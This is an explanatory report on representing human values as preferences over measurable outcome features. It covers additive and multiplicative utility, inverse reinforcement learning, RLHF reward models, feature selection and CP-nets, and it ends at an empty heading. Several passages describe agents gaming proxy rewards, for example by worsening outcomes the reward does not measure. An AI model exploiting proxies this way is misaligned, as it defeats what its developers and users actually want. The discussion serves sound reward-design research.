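# Approximating human values with preferences over features of outcomes

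## What a preference profile over outcome features is

A preference profile over outcome features describes what a person or group values in terms of measurable properties of outcomes. Someone lists the properties that matter in a decision, such as cost, speed or safety, and states which combinations are better and which are worse. An AI system can use the profile to rank plans that nobody has looked at yet. This is useful because people cannot inspect every route, budget or answer a machine might produce, but they can often say what they want more of and what they would give up to get it. However, the profile is only a summary of people's values, so it omits some of what they care about.

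### The terms, and three bus plans

An *outcome* is a complete way things could turn out, such as a finished plan, the whole path a robot takes, or a model's answer to a question. A *feature* is a measurable property of an outcome. The *feature library* is the fixed list of features used to describe every outcome, and an outcome's *feature vector* is its values for those features, in order.

For example, a city's AI planner might compare three bus plans on speed, low cost and step-free access (how far passengers can travel without climbing a step). It scores each plan from 0 to 10 on each feature. Higher is always better, so a cheaper plan gets a higher score for low cost. The last column gives each plan's score for Ana, a resident, calculated with the formula below.

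| Plan | Speed | Low cost | Step-free access | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5.4 |
| R | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4.6 |

A *preference profile* is one person's or group's statement of which feature combinations are better or worse. It can be more or less detailed. Ana might say only that she prefers (8, 6, 2) to (5, 4, 8), or that a faster bus is better whenever cost and access stay the same. She might instead put a number on how much each feature counts. Voting theorists use "preference profile" to mean the list of everyone's rankings. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), a paper on training language models from human judgments, also uses the phrase this way. This report uses "set of rankings" for that list.

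A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The simplest useful kind is the *additive* (or linear) *score*:

U(x) = w1·f1(x) + w2·f2(x) + ... + wn·fn(x)

Here f1(x) is the value of outcome x on feature 1, and the *weight* w1 is how much one unit of that feature counts. Ana's weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.2 each for low cost and step-free access, so plan P gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4. Adding features up like this makes sense only if her preferences over some features do not depend on the levels of the others.

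Weights set the exchange rates between features. Ana, for example, would give up three points of step-free access for one point of speed. Multiplying all her weights by five changes the plans' scores to 32, 27 and 23 but keeps their order and the exchange rates the same. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) explains that only the direction of the weight vector matters, so a score with n features has n − 1 free numbers to find. The score for the bus plans has three features, so it has two free numbers.

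A *constraint* is a condition that an acceptable outcome must meet, however it scores on other features. If the law requires at least 4 points of step-free access, plan P fails and Q becomes Ana's best remaining option. Extra speed cannot make P acceptable, even though two more points of speed make up for six lost points of access in Ana's weighted sum.

### Better, and by how much

Ordinal preferences give only the order of the options. Ana puts P first, then Q, then R. Cardinal preferences also give the size of the gaps between options. On Ana's scores, P beats Q by 1.0 and Q beats R by 0.8. Squaring the three scores gives 40.96, 29.16 and 21.16, which keeps the order but changes the gaps to 11.8 and 8.0. The original and squared scores therefore express the same ordinal preferences but different cardinal ones.

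The two sets of scores conflict when Ana faces a gamble. Suppose the city offers her either plan Q for certain or a lottery that delivers P with probability p and R otherwise. If her original scores measure strength of preference, she should be indifferent when p = (5.4 − 4.6) / (6.4 − 4.6), or about 0.44. If the squared scores do, she should be indifferent at about 0.40. Asking Ana which probability makes her indifferent would therefore distinguish the two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this sense of utility precise in 1947. They proved that anyone whose choices among lotteries satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Those choices determine everything about the function except its zero point and its unit. They don't establish a unit that two people share, which is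 a problem for anyone who wants to add Ana's utility to her neighbour's.

Much of the preference data that AI developers collect is ordinal. An annotator sees two answers and picks one. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how, with a single comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong feelings in opposite directions, because each option wins half the time in both cases. Two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, but only under some assumptions about how preferences depend on features.

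### Why the score is only an approximation

Suppose the city draws up another plan, S, which also scores (8, 6, 2) but drops the only stop outside a hospital. Ana's score for S is 6.4, the same as for P, however much she cares about the hospital. Changing the weights or the formula would not separate the two plans, because any function of the feature vector gives the same score to outcomes with equal feature vectors.

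Dong and colleagues give a small example of this. Three possible answers to a question have two yes-or-no features, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and people prefer the answer with both features to the answer (1, 0) two times in three. A score that uses only the first feature must rate those two answers equally, so it wrongly predicts an even split. Adding the second feature lets a score tell them apart. Dong and colleagues also prove that the loss from merging distinguishable answers never grows when a new set of features keeps every distinction the old set made and adds more. However, the extra distinctions can reveal disagreements between people that no single score fits.

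Even with a perfect feature library, the chosen form of score can express only some rankings. An additive score with non-negative weights can produce all six possible orderings of plans P, Q and R, but this changes if we add a compromise plan M, halfway between P and Q, with vector (6.5, 5, 5). An additive score always places M exactly halfway between P and Q (5.9 for Ana), so no weights can put it above both. Yet a resident who dislikes lopsided plans might reasonably prefer M to either.

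This case can be fixed by replacing each feature score with its logarithm and weighting the three equally, which ranks the plans by the product of their scores. The product is 162.5 for M, 160 for Q, 135 for R and 96 for P. The score is still a weighted sum, but of different features, so how much an additive score can express depends heavily on the features chosen. Some preferences can't be captured by any rescaling of individual features, such as those of a passenger who cares about step-free access only on buses fast enough to be worth taking.

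*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) bounds the effect of this error in one setting, where a program watches an expert and tries to do as well by the expert's own unstated standard. If that standard equals a weighted sum of the known features plus some leftover, the program's shortfall is at most a constant times the largest leftover in any situation. This is reassuring when the leftover is small everywhere, but much less so in the hospital case, because a single situation in which the missing consideration is large makes the bound useless.

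### Where the idea comes from

In decision analysis, preferences over features of outcomes go back at least to Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which sets out how a person who wants several conflicting things can work out a utility function over all of them. The book calls the features attributes, and the field still calls the result multi-attribute utility. The preface gives the choice of the book's title as an example, since the title had to convey the subject, be short and sell copies only to people who would want one. Keeney and Raiffa call their approach prescriptive, meaning that it is intended to help ordinary intelligent people make hard choices rather than to explain how people actually choose or how a perfect reasoner would. Keeney's *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* applied the method to public decisions in which interested parties want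 very different things and the pros and cons are usually weighed informally.

In that tradition, a person answers an analyst's questions. Computer scientists arrived at the same formula by watching behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward that somebody has to write. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) instead starts with behaviour that is already optimal and looks for the reward it optimises. For large problems, Ng and Russell approximated the reward as a weighted sum of features. Their main difficulty was that many rewards fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour), so they added rules of thumb that favour rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. Shi and Knox summarise that paper's case for linearity: it keeps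 the computation feasible, it is generally sufficient, and any curvature can go into the features, as the logarithms did for plan M.

Abbeel and Ng used driving as their standing example. A driver trades off features such as following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could write down the right weights for these features. If value is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a way of driving depends only on the expected total of each feature, with later moments counting for less. A program that matches the expert's totals therefore does as well as the expert whatever the true weights are, without having to learn them. However, two drivers with equal totals count as equally good even if one of them does something dreadful that the features leave out, as plan S illustrates.

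Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2019 to start from a person's mental models. Earlier work had shown that behaviour alone cannot determine what an imperfectly rational agent prefers, so Armstrong started with what he called partial preferences. A partial preference compares two cases in someone's mental picture of a situation that differ in one respect, with the rest held constant. Examples are being rich rather than poor or, for Ana, having a faster bus at the same cost and access. Roughly, a researcher would ask the person short hypothetical questions that do not push them into an unusual frame of mind, group similar answers, and extend each group to cover all situations. The researcher would then put the groups on a common scale and add them up, weighted by intensity. The person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise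 or lower these weights. The result is a utility function for that person at that time.

Extending the answers is the hard part. Someone may value happy conscious experience without knowing which physical systems are conscious, and Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet resolve that kind of uncertainty. He was more optimistic about approximation. He argued that a rough version of the ideal utility function might differ from it a great deal and still avoid disasters, because any outcome that people would plainly recognise as terrible must conflict with preferences the process has already collected. This argument depends on the breadth of the collection, so it has some force for a process that draws on everything a person cares about, but very little for a library of three features.

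The largest current use of learned preferences is in language models. A *reward model* is a function, usually learned from human judgments, that scores an AI system's outputs during training. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a training method in which developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, fit a reward model to them, and train the model to produce outputs that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several later stages of training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In its account, RLHF is used to capture style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

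Some of these systems still use the additive score. Halpern and colleagues explain that one way to build a reward model is to remove the final layer of a trained language model and use the numbers it then outputs as the feature vector of an answer. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted to people's comparisons. This is the same formula as Ana's, but the features no longer have names like speed or low cost, and developers often train them along with the weights.

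## Choosing the features

A score depends only on the features recorded in the library, as in the example of the bus plan that dropped the hospital stop. A developer can build the library by asking people what matters to them and finding ways to measure it, or by extracting features from choices people have already made.

### From objectives to measurements

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney criticizes people's tendency to look at the available alternatives before asking what they want from them. He recommends starting with what they want, which he calls value-focused thinking. This suits an AI planner particularly well, because many of the options don't exist until the planner generates them.

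The procedure starts with a list of everything people want from the decision. For each item, the analyst asks why it is important. If the answer is some further objective, the item was only a means, and the further objective goes on the list. The questions stop at objectives that matter in their own right for this decision, which Keeney calls fundamental objectives. The developer then looks for a measurable variable for each one. Shi and Knox work through a driving example:

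| What people first ask for | Fundamental objective | Measured variable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Less time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Lower cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Less passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

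Choosing features without asking why people care about them would lead to bad outcomes. For example, a car rewarded only for avoiding traffic would take an empty road even if it doubled the journey time.

Where the questions stop depends on the person and the decision. One student wants to learn more only to earn a higher salary, while another enjoys knowing things. Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* notes that an end in one decision can be a means in a broader one. Speed might be an end for the city's bus planner but only a means for an official trying to get more people into work.

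The variables in the last column differ in quality. Seconds and dollars are natural measures, which everyone interprets the same way. A satisfaction score is a constructed measure, made up for the purpose. Peak acceleration is a proxy, which matters only because of its presumed link to collisions. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) recommends measures that are unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Peak acceleration isn't direct, since it can be high when a car brakes hard to avoid a child and close to zero when a car rolls slowly into a cyclist.

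Shi and Knox give three ways that proxies go wrong, with a remedy for each:

- If no measurable proxy exists, the developer splits the objective into more concrete parts that do have proxies.
- If the developer cannot observe the proxy during training, a variable further up the causal chain can replace it. A simulator has no real passengers to ask about comfort, for instance, but it can record jerk.
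- If an agent could game the proxy, the developer adds more proxies, chosen so that gaming all of them at once would require behaviour close to the real objective.

The remedy for gaming is the hardest to apply because the developer has to foresee how an agent might satisfy every proxy without achieving the underlying objective. Shi and Knox also assume that some set of measurable variables captures each fundamental objective. If none does, they suggest redefining the objective, which could replace what people want with something that can be measured.

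### How complete a list people can write

People are surprisingly bad at the first step, listing what matters to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students what was relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had recently made. Each student wrote a list unaided, ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28, and then matched the ticked items to the original list. The 62 students who completed the task correctly wrote down 7.4 objectives on average and ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written. When the students ranked their objectives, 71% had left at least one of their top five off their original list, and 10% had left off the most important one. A printed list probably encourages some people to tick things they don't much care about, so the number of omissions may be too high, but that doesn't easily explain why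 students left out objectives they ranked so highly.

An analyst can therefore show people a list of candidates once they have tried on their own. Teaching notes from Helsinki University of Technology collect other prompts from Keeney's work, such as asking what is wrong with the present situation, what objective an existing rule serves, or what someone else affected by the decision would want. Asking what hospital patients would want might have revealed the missing bus stop.

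Groups tend to have the opposite problem and list too many objectives. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues describe how this happens in environmental decisions in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*. Each stakeholder knows one field in detail, scientists want their existing indicators included, and some people add objectives that favour the option they already prefer. This is compatible with the business school result because the students worked alone, whereas a facilitator in a public decision tries to include everybody's concerns.

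A longer list can also distort the weights. Marttunen and colleagues review experiments on "splitting bias", in which dividing an objective into parts changes its total weight even though the split adds no information. If the bus planner replaces speed with "time waiting" and "time on board", residents may give the two together more weight than they gave speed, even if they care about speed no more than before.

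### Tests for a feature set

Keeney and Raiffa proposed five tests for a set of objectives. Goodwin and Wright's *Decision Analysis for Management Judgment* (2004) illustrates them with the owner of a small printing business who has to choose between seven offices.

- *Complete:* the list includes everything that concerns the owner.
- *Operational:* the owner can compare the offices on each item. If "image" is too vague to score, it needs splitting up or a proxy.
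- *Decomposable:* the owner can judge each item without considering the others. If comfort depends on size, the two need regrouping.
- *Non-redundant:* no two items record the same thing, which would count it twice.
- *Small:* the owner divides items no further than scoring requires, and drops any item on which all the offices are equal.

These tests conflict with each other. Splitting "image" into parts that the owner can score makes the list longer. Merging comfort and size into "working conditions" removes the dependence between them but leaves a broader item that is harder to score. Goodwin and Wright expect several attempts before a list is acceptable, and mention a study of nuclear waste transport in which the analysts revised their list repeatedly as they came to understand the problem.

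The advice on size also needs care when an AI system will generate the options. If all seven offices have identical parking, the owner can safely ignore parking because the choice is only among those seven. But an AI bus planner can always produce another plan. If every plan so far keeps the hospital stop, the stop may look irrelevant until the planner finds a plan that saves time by removing it. Goodwin and Wright also suggest testing for redundancy by checking whether deleting an item would change the best choice, but the result holds only for the options that the owner has compared.

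### Which variables to measure

Shi and Knox treat choosing a small set of features as an optimisation problem. They draw the candidate variables as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops, and give every variable a cost for measuring and maintaining it. The developer marks the variables that the reward should account for. A selection *covers* a variable if it includes that variable, or if the variable has causes in the graph and the selection covers all of them. The task is to find the selection with the lowest total cost that covers every marked variable.

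Suppose a developer of a driving system draws up these five candidates, with invented costs:

| Variable | Direct causes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | None | 1 |
| Traffic | None | 5 |
| Trip duration | Distance, traffic | 2 |
| Fuel cost | Distance, trip duration | 3 |
| Passenger satisfaction | Trip duration | 6 |

The developer wants to account for the last three. Measuring them directly costs 11. Measuring distance and traffic costs 6 and covers all three, because together they cover trip duration, which helps to cover the other two. Measuring distance and trip duration also covers all three and costs only 3. No other choice costs less. Covering trip duration requires measuring either trip duration itself (2) or both of its causes (6). Measuring it directly costs less but still leaves fuel cost, which requires measuring either distance (1) or fuel cost itself (3).

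Trying every combination becomes impractical as the graph grows. Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers the marked variables exactly when it blocks every path of arrows leading to them from a variable with no causes. The task is therefore a *minimum cut* problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. One can picture each variable as a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, and each arrow as a pipe of unlimited capacity. Water enters at the variables with no causes and drains out at the marked ones. The lowest total cost of blocking all the water equals the greatest flow the pipes can carry. In the example, 2 units can flow through traffic and trip duration and 1 unit through distance and fuel cost, so no cover can have a total cost below 3.

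The proof is sound, but the definition of coverage assumes that measuring the causes of something is as good as measuring the thing itself. The example's reward omits passenger satisfaction because trip duration is its only listed cause, so a car that brakes hard at every junction but arrives on time gets full reward. If the developer adds harsh braking as a second cause, at a cost of 4, the cheapest cover becomes distance, trip duration and harsh braking, for a total of 7. Training an agent is likely to expose missing causes like this, because the agent loses no reward by making an unmeasured outcome worse.

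Even a complete graph may not be enough. Distance and trip duration might determine fuel cost exactly, but a weighted sum of them could still get it wrong. Over a fixed distance, a car burns a lot of fuel when it goes very slowly or very fast and less in between, but the weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily as the trip takes longer. Outcomes can also depend on chance. Speed and traffic affect the risk of a collision, but we can't use them to tell which of two otherwise identical trips ended in one.

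This step can also bring back objectives that the "why" questions removed. If measuring traffic cost 0.5 instead of 5, the lowest-cost cover would be distance and traffic, even though the questions had removed "avoid traffic". Decision analysts usually warn against this. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, advises against scoring a means such as fewer pipeline accidents alongside ends such as fewer deaths, because that counts the same benefit twice. The original cover of distance and trip duration overlaps similarly, since longer distances cause longer trips. The weights that Shi and Knox later fit to people's preferences could in principle correct for the overlap. Shi and Knox report no trial of the method with people or trained agents, so it's unclear how often an expert could draw the graph accurately enough. A cautious developer could train on the lowest-cost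 cover and still survey passengers on a sample of trips.

### Features learned from people's choices

Listing features by hand is harder for a chatbot's answers, which can differ in many ways. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) extracts features automatically from seven datasets in which people chose between answers. The method has three steps.

1. *Find how the answers differ.* A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content, and the researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active for any pair. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value that the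 second does.
2. *Describe the features.* Another language model reads five pairs with high values for a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A further model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't correlate significantly with its values.
3. *Relate the features to people's choices.* For each feature, the researchers fit the model

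Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice with length held constant.

Only the third step uses people's choices. The first two steps identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences we could learn about from a dataset. The third identifies expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices.

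A short list of features can capture much of what a reward model learns about people's choices. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the 32 features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. On average they achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, though this ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict. These results are shares of what models could predict, and the reward model is itself far from perfect, so much of what drives people's choices remains unexplained.

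The table gives some of the strongest effects in four of the datasets. Each number is the percentage-point change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | Favoured | Disfavoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a site that compares chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
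| Community Alignment | Annotators choosing among four answers with deliberately different values | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Emphasising sustainability (−34) |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators judging an AI assistant | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Annotators discussing contentious topics with 21 models | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |

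The preferences in these datasets often conflict. Flippant jokes help an answer on Chatbot Arena and Reddit but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's users like an informal tone, which PRISM's annotators strongly dislike. HH-RLHF's annotators prefer answers that deflect unethical requests, while Chatbot Arena's users penalise refusals more than any other feature. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. Some of these conflicts may come from the setting, since the same person could enjoy a joke on Reddit and resent it in reply to a serious question.

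Movva and colleagues also used the features to change what a reward model learned. In the Chatbot Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. They reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other sections. The gain came from relabelling the pairs, so it doesn't show how well deleting them would work.

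### Comparing the two kinds of library

A hand-written library leaves out features nobody thought of, and a learned library leaves out features that didn't vary in the data. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, for example, developers can't learn from the data whether people prefer secular or traditional answers. The features in a learned library therefore depend on how developers generate the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from many models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and refusal. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and its features mostly concern topics and the kind of advice given.

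Learned libraries include features that people might never think to list. Few people would mention bullet points if asked what they value in a chatbot, but the largest effect in Community Alignment is a 48-point penalty for using prose instead of lists. A possible middle course is to ask a language model to propose the features, as Inverse Constitutional AI does. Movva and colleagues compared their method with it, taking the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena.

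Hand-written features are easier to understand because someone decided what each one meant before measuring it. Learned features are described only afterwards, and the description may fit badly. On Chatbot Arena, 10 of the 32 learned features had no description that passed the correlation test. The descriptions that passed seem reasonably good. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. About 60% of annotators' written explanations of their choices matched at least one active feature, compared with about a third for randomly chosen inactive features.

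Other researchers take features from inside the language model, which can contain far too many for people to check. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to describe the features, and the descriptions include ethical themes such as privacy and respect. *SparseRM* (2025) examines the ten features that best separate preferred from rejected answers on a test of truthfulness, and links four of them to judging whether a statement is correct. One of the four is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks", which fits well, but another is about joking and pranks and could equally be detecting humour.

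A hand-written list of features reflects the concerns of whoever helped draw it up, including any who added objectives to help their favoured option, while a learned list reflects the concerns of whoever supplied the choices. Averaging those choices can hide what minorities prefer. For example, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, although annotators overall strongly disfavour prose.

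### When a feature predicts choices but isn't a value

The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment seems to come from annotators rejecting answers that went off topic. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

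The regression cannot distinguish these explanations, because it holds only length constant. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause people's choices, but point out that a model can learn the features either way. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability could mark down a good answer to someone who asked how to cut their home's emissions. HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its annotators disliked answers that expressed uncertainty, probably because they wanted help when it was possible, but a model trained on their choices may learn only to sound certain.

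Keeney's "why" question is also a useful check on learned features. If leaving out sustainability matters only because it keeps the answer relevant, then relevance is the objective, and the developer should measure relevance instead. The refusals on Chatbot Arena are a harder case, since a user who asked for sexual content and voted for the answer that supplied it may have valued the content itself. The researchers reversed those votes because they judged the answers unsafe, and in doing so may have overruled a real preference.

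## Stating which combinations of features are better

Once there is a feature library, someone has to state which combinations of features are better. If every feature is a yes-or-no property, n features give 2^n combinations. Three features give 8, which Ana could rank in a few minutes, but twenty give 1,048,576. Any practical method therefore assumes some structure in a person's preferences, so that a few answers settle many comparisons. Stronger assumptions reduce the number of questions needed, but they rule out more preferences that people might have.

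### Additive scores

The additive score requires one of the strongest assumptions, that the features are *mutually preferentially independent*. A group of features is *preferentially independent* of the rest if a person's ranking of the combinations within the group stays the same whatever values the other features are fixed at. The features are mutually preferentially independent if this holds for every group.

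Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that this condition is enough for an additive score when at least three features matter, the features vary continuously, and the person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. The score then has the form

U(x) = v1(f1(x)) + v2(f2(x)) + ... + vn(fn(x))

where each v is a curve that turns the level of one feature into points. Ana's weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The theorem doesn't carry over to yes-or-no features. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample in 1959 with only five of them, although such cases are contrived.

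Checking the features one at a time is not enough to show that an additive score will work. Suppose Ben, another resident, always wants more speed, lower cost and better access. If step-free access scores 8, he prefers a bus that scores 8 for speed and 4 for low cost to one that scores 5 for speed and 6 for low cost. If access scores only 2, he prefers the cheaper bus, because he expects to spend money on taxis. His preference for more of each feature never depends on the other features, but his trade-off between speed and cost depends on access. No additive score can represent these preferences, because v1(8) + v2(4) would have to be both greater and less than v1(5) + v2(6).

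A simpler failure involves Carla, who lives beside the bus route. By day she prefers a fast bus to a quiet one, and by night a quiet bus to a fast one. Let t be the points for the time and b the points for the type of bus:

1. By day, t(day) + b(fast) > t(day) + b(quiet), so b(fast) > b(quiet).
2. By night, t(night) + b(quiet) > t(night) + b(fast), so b(quiet) > b(fast).
3. These contradict each other, so no additive score fits Carla's preferences.

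A developer could fix this by adding a feature called "suits the hour", which equals 1 for a fast bus by day or a quiet bus by night. But the developer would first have to know that the value of speed and quiet depends on the time of day.

### Scores that let features interact

Debreu's condition applies to outcomes that are certain. Ranking lotteries by the expected value of an additive score requires a stronger condition, *additive independence*, which means that the person cares about the chance of each value of each feature, but not about which values occur together.

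For example, a wheelchair user may need a working lift at both ends of a trip. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both lifts work or neither does. In another, it decides which one of the two works. Each lift works half the time in both lotteries, so an additive utility must rate the lotteries equally. But the wheelchair user can travel half the time in the first lottery and never in the second. An additive utility could still rank the certain outcomes correctly, with two working lifts above one and one above none.

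A *multiplicative* score can handle this case. For two features it is

U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + k·k1·k2·u1·u2

Here u1 and u2 run from 0 to 1, and k1 is the utility when the first feature is at its best and the other at its worst. The constant k makes U equal 1 when both are at their best. If either lift working alone is worth 0.1, then k is 80 and the last term adds 0.8 when both lifts work. The lottery between both lifts working and neither working is worth 0.5, and the lottery over which one works is worth 0.1. If the features were instead two bus routes to the same hospital, each alone might be worth 0.9, because either would do. The last term would then be −0.8 when both routes run, and the passenger would prefer the lottery that guarantees one route.

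For n features the formula becomes

1 + k·U = (1 + k·k1·u1)(1 + k·k2·u2)...(1 + k·kn·un)

Keeney and Raiffa's condition for it is *mutual utility independence*, which means that a person's preferences among lotteries over any group of features don't depend on the levels at which the other features are fixed. Under this condition, the utility must be either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form needs only one more number than the additive one, a constant k that governs every interaction, so it can't represent two lifts as complements and two routes as substitutes in the same score. It also can't represent Carla's preferences, because improving a feature always raises the score.

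*Generalised additive independence* is more flexible. The developer divides the features into groups, which may overlap, and adds up one score per group:

U(x) = u1(group 1) + u2(group 2) + ... + um(group m)

The lifts can form one group and the routes another, each with its own table of values. Carla's preferences need a group containing both time and bus type. This form requires that two lotteries be equally good whenever they give the same chances to every combination within each group. Twenty yes-or-no features in ten groups of three need at most 80 numbers, but a single group of all twenty would need more than a million, so the form helps only if most features do not interact.

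### CP-nets

All these scores require numbers, but many people would rather say which of two things they prefer. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, designed a representation for users who don't have the patience, or sometimes the ability, to give a full utility function. A *CP-net*, short for conditional preference network, is a diagram with one node per feature. Arrows run to each feature from its *parents*, the features that its preferred value depends on. Each node has a *conditional preference table*, which ranks that feature's values for every combination of its parents' values, all else being equal.

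Carla's CP-net has one arrow:

**Time → Bus type**

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Time | None | Day over night |
| Bus type | Day | Fast over quiet |
| Bus type | Night | Quiet over fast |

The net treats "fast" and "quiet" as two values of one feature because a statement that holds all else equal cannot trade one feature against another. If speed and noise were separate features, Carla could say that she prefers fast to slow and quiet to loud, but not that she prefers a fast, loud bus to a slow, quiet one.

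An *improving flip* changes one feature to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. Carla can flip from a fast bus at night to a quiet bus at night, then to a quiet bus by day, then to a fast bus by day. Each flip is an improvement, so these three rows put all four outcomes in order.

The order also ranks a quiet bus by day, which is the wrong type for the hour, above a quiet bus at night, which is the right type, although Carla never stated this directly. In general, missing the preferred value of a parent is worse than missing the preferred value of one of its children. Anyone drawing an arrow should check that the person accepts this priority.

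If Carla doesn't care when the bus runs, no ranking can fit her net. A fast bus by day beats a quiet bus by day, which is as good as a quiet bus at night. That beats a fast bus at night, which is as good as a fast bus by day, so a fast bus by day would have to be better than itself. One solution is to treat the time as part of the situation. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, do this with an extension called SEP-nets, which use scenario variables to set the context and compare outcomes only within the same scenario. Carla's SEP-net would compare buses running at the same time of day, without ranking day against night.

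#### Finding the best outcome

Finding the best outcome is easy if the CP-net is *acyclic*, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. The planner first gives each feature without parents its preferred value. It then follows the arrows, choosing the best value of each feature given its parents' values. In Carla's net, the planner chooses day, then fast. If the timetable fixes the time at night, the planner keeps that value and chooses quiet. The work grows in proportion to the number of features.

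Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with a medical record of six components, including scans, a graph and doctors' notes. A doctor states how each component should be displayed, depending on how the others are. At first the system hides the CT image, so it shows the graph and the X-ray with its regions marked. If a viewer zooms in on part of the CT image, the system fixes that choice and recalculates the rest, switching to a plain X-ray and a summary of the notes.

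#### Comparing two given outcomes

Comparing two outcomes can be much harder. To show that one is better, the planner has to find a sequence of improving flips from the worse to the better, and a wrong flip can lead to a dead end. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, someone prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. They want a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. The planner might have to work out whether a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt.

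Changing the jacket to black and then the shirt to white proves that it is. But a planner that first changed the trousers to black would get stuck, because no improving flip turns them white again. With three features, it can go back and try the jacket. With many features, the number of sequences to try can be enormous.

For yes-or-no features, the time needed to compare two outcomes grows with the square of the number of features when each feature has at most one parent. The comparison is also reasonably fast when each feature has a few parents, provided the arrows form no loop even if their directions are ignored. In acyclic nets that have loops when directions are ignored, the problem can be NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In some nets, the number of flips in even the shortest proof that one outcome beats another grows exponentially with the number of features.

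A planner that only needs to list outcomes in a reasonable order can avoid these searches. To compare two outcomes, it finds each feature that differs between them while everything above that feature in the diagram is the same. If one outcome has the better value on all these features, the planner can list it first. Boutilier and colleagues prove that these comparisons are enough to order any set of outcomes consistently with the net. Many other orders may also fit the net, so the planner shouldn't report this one as the person's own ranking.

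#### Why many pairs stay unranked

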